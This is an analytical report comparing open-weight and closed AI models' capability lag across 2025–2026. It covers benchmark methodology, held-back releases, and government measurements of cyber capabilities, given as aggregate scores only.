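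This estimate uses the same index that gave 3.5 months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so it is not evidence from private tests. It is longer mainly because of the method. Unlike the October estimate, it includes the time since the release of closed models that no Chinese model has matched yet. In the data Epoch AI used, no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, more than eight months after its release. The estimate also treats models as tied only if their scores differ by at most one point, which is stricter than the statistical test behind the four-month figure. And in 2023 and early 2024, Chinese models were further behind than the best open-weight models, which came from Meta and Mistral AI.

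Small changes in the index can affect the seven-month estimate too. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about two points below o3 in the data behind that estimate, but less than a point below it in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. With the newer scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have counted as level with o3 in December under the one-point rule.

Epoch AI published the furniture test in September 2026, using 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. A short machine-written news item, DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* (2026), adds that the furniture was deliberately assembled wrongly and that the model has to find the mistake by comparing each photo with the manual. According to DoNews, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, and the open-weight model seven months behind was Moonshot's Kimi K3.

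Epoch AI had earlier tried a simpler version at a staff retreat. Staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked at which step each part first appears. Epoch AI also judged that AI was generally weaker at visual and spatial reasoning than at text reasoning, though it was improving quickly.

The seven-month estimate is approximate because the test has only 60 photos, each marked right or wrong. Chance could move a middling score by about 13 percentage points either way. If the best closed score rose steadily, it gained about five points a month, so 13 points is roughly two and a half months of progress. The test also covers a narrow skill, so it is better evidence about open-weight models' vision than about their general ability.

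### Why private tests give a longer lag

Some of the possible explanations imply that public tests understate the lag, and others that private tests overstate it. Several are probably true.

Private tests are often harder than public ones and cover different subjects. In CAISI's table, all four models score at least 90% on the three mathematics tests, so even a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in score. V4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, almost as much as on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out. In the WeirdML study, the lag was longer on reasoning tests than in other categories, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the cause could be either secrecy or subject. Testing models on the public and private halves of a single benchmark would separate the two.

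If a developer fails to remove test questions from its training data, its model can score well by remembering the answers. This problem, called contamination, makes the lag on public tests look shorter when open-weight developers filter less carefully than closed ones. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind and see which models' scores fall most. R1 still scored close to o1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, so contamination was probably not the main reason for its strong mathematics scores. This result is only weak evidence about models released since.

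**Training towards known tests.** Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark. The model then learns the skill, but only in a narrow form, so new questions of the same kind won't reveal the training. If open-weight and closed developers did this equally, the effect would largely cancel out in a same-day score gap. It doesn't cancel out in a backward-looking lag, which compares an open-weight model with an older closed one, because the open-weight developer has had more time to prepare for the same public tests.

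Unless CAISI changed its settings, its results suggest that two newer models improved more on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test, than in general. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 63.0% on this test in December 2025. DeepSeek's V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.4 mini 73%, although V4 is only level with GPT-5 overall and GPT-5.4 mini ranks slightly lower. GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so the pattern is not limited to open-weight models. V4 beats GPT-5.4 mini by three points on PortBench and by an average of three points on the six other tests they both took, but does no better on CTF-Archive-Diamond. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned V4 to public tests much more than OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4 mini.

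Narrower training data may explain why open-weight models lag further on private tests. Large companies with closed models have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. If this leaves open-weight models weaker on unfamiliar tasks, the longer lag on private tests reflects a real weakness. The WeirdML researchers suspect that the lag in real work is longer still, because developers also train on the kinds of checkable task that private benchmarks contain, but they call this speculation. Tests released after all the models being compared would help, because no developer could have prepared for them. If the lag remained long on such tests across many subjects, narrow training would be the better explanation.

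**Faulty hosting.** Someone who runs a private test on a Chinese model usually doesn't want to send the questions to its developer. The WeirdML researchers, METR and Epoch AI therefore use other companies that host the open weights and promise not to keep the data. Bugs in these services can make a model perform slightly worse without anyone noticing, which lengthens the measured lag, especially on private tests.

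CAISI avoided the problem by running V4 on rented Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, so outside hosting cannot explain CAISI's eight-month estimate. But GPQA Diamond is a set of short science questions, and matching that score doesn't rule out a configuration error that appears only in long agent tasks, where V4 did badly.

**Weak elicitation.** A test can also understate a model's ability if the tester uses unsuitable instructions, too small a budget or poor software for connecting the model to its tools. CAISI used the same basic agent program for every model, with a limit of a million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these.

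Weak elicitation can lower a model's score substantially. DeepSeek used its own software to test an August 2026 update of V4 Pro and reported 87.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The testing company Vals AI, using different software, measured 54.7%. But weak elicitation lengthens the measured lag only if open-weight models lose more from it than closed ones do. To find out, a tester would have to run each model twice, once with the same software for all models and once with whatever its developer recommends, and compare how much the scores differ.

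Some closed developers have access to private test problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. To test a closed model, ARC Prize has to send its semi-private puzzles to the developer's own servers, while puzzles for open-weight models go to outside hosts. If a closed company trained on this material, its models would cross thresholds too early and the private lag would look too long. FrontierMath and the ARC tests make up four of the WeirdML study's eight private benchmarks. Recalculating the lag without them would be an easy first check. Another would be to compare OpenAI's scores on the FrontierMath problems it has with its scores on the rest.

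None of the errors that lengthen the private lag fully explains the difference. CAISI hosted V4 itself, and no AI developer built or funded PortBench. V4 still scored only 44% on it, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older, though poor elicitation could account for some of that gap. An eight-month lag is therefore believable for hard and unfamiliar tasks in the spring of 2026, but the ten-month end of the WeirdML range relies more on doubtful data. The strict ECI lag of six to seven months lies between the two groups of estimates, perhaps partly because the index includes both public tests and private ones such as WeirdML.

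A private test can also show a short lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results from AA-Briefcase, whose office tasks are fully private. In July 2026, Kimi K3 had a chess-style rating of 1,543, 31 points below Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K2.6, released less than three months before Kimi K3, scored 816.

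## July to December 2026: Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 shortened the lag considerably but was still more than four months behind the closed frontier on the ECI, although Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead" was gone.

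### What Kimi K3 could do

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, about three times as many as Kimi K2. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of attention that requires less computation. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. These 69 layers instead carry forward a compact running summary of the text. The other 24 layers use ordinary attention.

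K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked first in Arena's front-end coding rankings, where people vote on web pages the models built. In the results Moonshot published for 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

K3 was less of a bargain than earlier Chinese models. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $0.32 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It was also slow, taking nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase's office projects.

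scaling01 objects that Moonshot's 35 benchmarks cannot show that K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Agent and vision tests make up 24 of them. The list has no serious mathematics, no long-context tests and nothing on hacking, where NIST later found K3 ahead of GLM-5.2. The missing long-context tests matter because open-weight models can be weak there. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

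### How far behind Kimi K3 was

scaling01 compared K3 with the closed models just above and just below it. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, these were Fable 5, released 37 days before K3's announcement, and Opus 4.8, released 49 days before. That gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 fell between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which gives 4.4 to 5.3 months.

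The table follows the definition of the lag by using only the closed model above, and adds the time until people could download the weights. It also includes the Progress Index, which Raschka uses and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general ability.

| Scale | First closed model at K3's level | Months behind at announcement | Months behind when weights came out |
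|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) or earlier | at least 7.1 | at least 7.5 |

The shortest figure is uncertain because Artificial Analysis itself called K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If K3 only matched GPT-5.5, the lag at announcement was 2.8 months on the Intelligence Index too, close to the 2.9 months scaling01 gets from trend lines through the index's whole history.

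K3's results were uneven. It scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although it had comfortably passed that model on the Intelligence Index. Moonshot had concentrated on agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of that index, according to scaling01.

Epoch AI later gave K3 its own ECI score, which was 157.3 in data from 1 September, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This is almost two points above the preliminary 155.5, but the lag doesn't change, because GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, is still the first closed model to score higher than K3. If a closed model's lead of up to two points counts as a tie, the lag when the weights came out falls from 4.7 months to 3.1, the same as on the Progress Index.

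Among open-weight models released before K3, GLM-5.2 had the highest score in Epoch AI's September table, at 152.0. The first closed model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, the lag fell from 8.2 months to 4.7, and the score gap to Fable 5 fell from 10.5 points to 5.2. Axios was right that the lead had shrunk fast, but 5.2 points still correspond to more than four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

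That was a good result for a Chinese model, but not unprecedented. Epoch AI had found that the smallest gap between Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025 was four months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi noted that K3's preliminary ECI score fit the earlier Chinese trend, and argued that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. In thezvi's view, much of the gain came from making the model bigger, slower and more expensive, which Moonshot can't soon do again.

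### The forecast for matching Mythos Preview

scaling01 also estimated the forward-looking lag to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched for selected customers on 7 April. Mythos Preview has no ECI score from Epoch AI. Anthropic does publish scores on an index of its own that works in a similar way, and converting these gives an ECI of about 161, with an interval from 158 to 166.

Moonshot's best scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year. scaling01 extended that trend and expected the company to reach 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch in April. The 90% interval is 7.1 to 10.6 months. The same calculation gives 8.8 months for Z.ai. Moonshot's projected date was about five months away when K3 was announced.

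K3's higher score in September probably doesn't bring that date forward, because Epoch AI's update also raised Fable 5's score, from 160 to 162.5. Mythos Preview's estimate would presumably have risen by a similar amount, leaving K3 about as far from it as before.

scaling01's longer-term trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI, because Anthropic's ECI scores have been rising faster than those of any Chinese company. Neither forecast deserves much weight beyond a few months, since one large release on either side can change the slope.

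### SemiAnalysis's three eras

In SemiAnalysis's August 2026 study, Cloutier and colleagues timed how long open-weight models took to beat a closed model from the start of each of three eras, using different benchmarks for each era. The reasoning-era benchmarks include AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmarks for the current agent era are Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus (web research), τ³-Banking and DeepSWE (software engineering).

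| Era | Closed model | Counted from | First open-weight model ahead | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30 November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B | 19.7 |
| Reasoning | o1 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6.1 |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. They attribute this to a cycle in which a leading company makes a research advance and jumps ahead, other companies work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next advance.

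The direction is believable, but the halving depends on the choice of starting models. The study starts the third era with Opus 4.5 because it was the first agent that users found reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on the study's own tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 6.1, a drop of much less than half. For the second era, the study counts from the release of o1-preview but calls the model o1, and OpenAI did not release the full o1 until 5 December 2024. If the scores belong to the full o1, open-weight models caught up in 5.7 months, and there was little or no improvement between the second era and the third.

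These catch-up times also ignore what closed companies released in the meantime, so they aren't lags in the usual sense. When the May update of R1 overtook o1, for example, OpenAI's o3 was already six weeks old. Open-weight models have been catching up with a given closed model sooner, but closed companies have also been releasing new ones more often. According to the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.8 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 or 3.7 in the third.

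K3 also shows the limits of the study's benchmarks. It may score higher than Fable 5 on the third-era average, which would mean no lag behind Fable 5, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training their models to do well on public benchmarks.

### Mozilla's estimate from time horizons

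Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source AI, put the lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026. It used METR's time horizons, which in Mozilla's fit double every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag can be converted into a ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, while the best open-weight model on the same day would have one of about seven. The difference may hardly matter for tasks that take an hour or two, but it could determine whether a model usually succeeds at a ten-hour task.

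The agreement with the ECI's 4.4 months is encouraging, but it may partly be luck. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. METR had also tested few open-weight models, and where data are missing, the result depends on the assumptions used to fit the curve.

In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models, so they would catch up in less than a year. This faster doubling is more likely to reflect sparse data than a lasting advantage for companies with less compute.

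### GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo

Four more notable open-weight models came out by early December. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by late August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote that it and K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow. Mistral AI published the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, in late October, according to The Next Web.

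Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it later released the weights. The model is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once. Moonshot did not have to train a new base model, which helps explain how it could release a successor three months after K3. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company also removed hacking data before it released the weights.

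K3.1 Pro came closer to the closed frontier than K3 had. In Moonshot's own tests, it solved 65.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Its launch-day score of 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was three points below Opus 5.5 and two above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier. (K3's 57 in July came from an earlier version of the index, so it wasn't a better result.)

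Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) published the following scores, in per cent, mostly from its own test runs. FMR-Bench is Amazon's private set of tasks from its businesses, which range from retail to chip design.

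| Model | Access | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | FMR-Bench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | open-weight | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
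| Mistral Large 4 | open-weight | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 69.2 | 47.3 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 60.1 | 45.6 | 9.0 | 40.8 |

K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat every closed model in the table on the first two tests, so those tests show no lag. On FMR-Bench, however, K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 27 points and Ergo trails it by 20. Private tests also showed longer lags than public ones in the spring.

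Besides secrecy, a test's newness and difficulty could also explain the wide gap. K3.1 Pro scored little more than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, which is separate from Amazon's private test. The benchmark's version number, 0.1, suggests that it is new and that developers have had little time to prepare for it. It is also very hard, since even GPT-5.5 solved only 6.3% of the tasks.

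Amazon calls FMR-Bench the most objective of these measures because Amazon kept the data out of training. That is reasonable for K3.1 Pro and the closed models, whose developers presumably never saw the tasks. Ergo's score deserves more caution because Amazon knows its own businesses well and may have trained Ergo on similar work. That could explain why Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on this test but loses to it on the other three.

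Comparisons with older closed models give a rough estimate of the lag. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on FMR-Bench, so it was probably less than six and a half months behind on that benchmark when its weights came out. Mistral Large 4 scored well below GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE and FMR-Bench, so it was at least six months behind on both at release. GLM-5.3 matched GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE but scored 11 points lower on FMR-Bench.

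### Between releases, the lag grows by a day each day

On 3 December Raschka measured the lag again on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because nobody released a better open-weight model in that time.

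The whole period since K3 can be reconstructed from Raschka's figures, assuming no other open-weight model overtook K3 on this index before November.

| Date | Best open-weight model | First closed model at its level | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July (K3's weights come out) | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 95 |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 | 194 |
| 4 November (K3.1 Pro's weights come out) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 (1 September) | 64 |
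| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 93 |

The lag fell by 130 days between 3 and 4 November, from more than six months to two months. It averaged 129 days, or 4.2 months, over the full 130-day period, but only 80 days on the two release days. News coverage peaks on release days, so most people hear about the shortest lags.

Ergo did not stop the rise. It scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release and 177 days before Raschka's measurement. Since K3.1 Pro was already better, Ergo changed the lag only for people who want an American open-weight model. By Raschka's figures, the best of those models is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

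The score gap suggests that open-weight models were somewhat further behind in December than the 93-day lag implies. Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 31 points. Between Fable 5's release in June and 3 December, the best closed score had risen by at most 45 points, so at that average rate 31 points represent at least four months of progress. The 93-day lag did not yet reflect the large increase in the best closed score that came with Fable 5.2.

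### Models that companies hold back

All these lags are measured from public releases, so they depend on when companies choose to release models as well as on what they can build. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched with restricted access. When K3 came out, RANE (2026) pointed out that the rankings excluded Mythos because the public could not use it.

This omission made no difference to K3's lag on the ECI, because GPT-5.4 Pro had reached K3's level a month before Mythos Preview's launch. It matters more once open-weight models get close to Mythos Preview. On scaling01's estimates, the first public model of roughly Mythos Preview's ability was Fable 5, which came out 63 days after Mythos Preview's launch and 105 days after Anthropic's employees had access to it. A lag counted from Fable 5's release leaves out those 63 or 105 days.

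K3.1 Pro's lag may already be affected. The model scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so its lag is measured from Fable 5.1. If Mythos Preview would also have scored 337 or more, closed models had reached K3.1 Pro's level by 7 April, and the lag when the weights came out was 211 days instead of 64. It is unknown whether Mythos Preview would have scored that high, because scaling01 estimates that it was only slightly better than Fable 5.

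Labs also delayed releases in earlier years, so withheld models don't necessarily make the recent lag more misleading than earlier ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Measuring from the end of training would therefore add more to the 2023 lag than to the 2026 lag. However, scaling01 suspects that legal uncertainty about models with dangerous abilities was leading OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back much stronger models when K3 appeared.

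In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Such delays shorten the measured lag. If a closed company finishes a model in December and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in June, the measured lag is three months, although the company had the ability six months earlier. If the open-weight model came out in February instead, it would count as ahead of the closed frontier.

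Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A training delay slows the company's progress and gives followers time to catch up, whereas a pause on releases shortens only the measured lag, as long as work continues inside the company.

Open-weight developers also have delays, which lengthen the measured lag. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, and to K3.1 Pro for 12 days. Until then, each was a closed model by the usual definition. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 at launch and 64 days behind when its weights were published.

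Chinese export rules could lengthen this delay. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

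The draft had no visible effect on K3.1 Pro. A week after the proposal, Moonshot promised a release date for the model's weights, and it released them on that date. If licensing delayed the release of a later model's weights, foreign customers could still use the model through its developer's service. The lag between open-weight and closed models would then grow even if Chinese companies were as close to American ones as before.

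## 2025 and 2026: the lag in cyber capabilities

Researchers have repeatedly measured the lag in hacking, a dangerous ability. Most estimates published between June and October 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, about the same lag as in general ability.

### The UK institute's four to seven months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

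The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or web security. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. It matched them at all four grades, though the hardest has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

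The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges.

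V4 Pro did worse on this cyber range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the closed frontier in hacking. V4 Pro therefore trailed the frontier by at least seven months on this test, so the headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the lag in hacking then shrank, it did so while the strict lag on the ECI grew from 3.8 months in early 2025 to 7.0 in early 2026. Both could be true, because open-weight developers may have started serious work on security tasks later than on mathematics. But the 2026 figure comes from only two models, and the ranges of 4 to 7 and 6 to 10 months overlap.

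AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not adapt its software or instructions to them, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The token limit seems to matter less, since the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

However, larger token budgets can raise absolute results substantially. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens, which raised the model's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. The same study put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That is within the five to seven months that AISI's Andrew Strait gave in June, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

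### The joint tests of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The table below rounds the exact scores given in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

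| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% (average) |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model reached the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average) |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Runs that completed The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 (two best models) |

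The institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. They calculated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks from more areas of hacking, so K3's score has a wider confidence interval. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it doesn't account for the possibility that K3 is better at other parts of hacking than at building exploits. The results clearly put K3 behind the leading closed models, but they are too limited for a reliable estimate of the lag in months.

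K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. Those safeguards are on in the versions the public uses, so the table overstates the advantage an ordinary customer of a closed model would have.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

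Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

According to Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at finding software flaws but trails them at exploiting those flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests flaw detection, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, up from GLM-5.2's 24% two months earlier but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

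In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 16 October 2026), Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry estimated the lag using Epoch AI's own cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks with a modified version of the ECI's method. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. GLM-5.3 is weaker at this than at finding flaws, so an index with more weight on finding flaws would probably give a shorter lag.

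The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October compares GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If Epoch AI counted back from October, the lag on the day the weights came out would be about a month and a half shorter, or roughly five months. That would agree with Anthropic's account. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched just under five months before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

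### How the cyber lag compares with the general lag

GLM-5.2 allows the most direct comparison, because several organisations have measured both its hacking and its general ability. The table gives its lag on the day it came out.

| Measure | Ability | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1 | general | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
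| AISI, 70 short tasks | hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 |
| CAISI, cyber tests | hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| CAISI, all tests | general | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | hacking | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 |
| ECI | general | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.9 |

Estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months for general ability and from four to seven for hacking, so the estimate depends more on which test is used than on whether the test is about hacking. CAISI measured both and found that GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

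Epoch AI's figures for GLM-5.3 also suggest that the cyber lag and the general lag are similar. If K3 was still the best open-weight model on the ECI on 16 October, the general lag that day was 7.4 months, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, or 5.8 months if a two-point lead counts as a tie. The cyber lag of 6 to 7 months lies between these two figures.

In 2025, open-weight models may have trailed closed models by more in cyber capabilities than in general capabilities. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate a general lag of 4 to 8 months. The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's own cyber tests of models from that year.

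GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only four months old, but CAISI still judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, because the closed frontier had advanced quickly in those four months. AISI describes the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April as among the largest it has seen. It warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

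### Does distillation pass on less hacking skill?

K3 came close to the frontier on general benchmarks but scored less than half as high as the leading models on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. K3 would have learned Claude's programming and office skills but not its ability to build exploits.

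If that were a general rule, open-weight models would lag further in hacking than in other skills, but GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 don't. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai used the same base model for both and credits GLM-5.3's hacking skill to longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. A developer can therefore build this skill without a teacher model, much as DeepSeek did with mathematics, because a program can often check whether an attempt at a security task worked.

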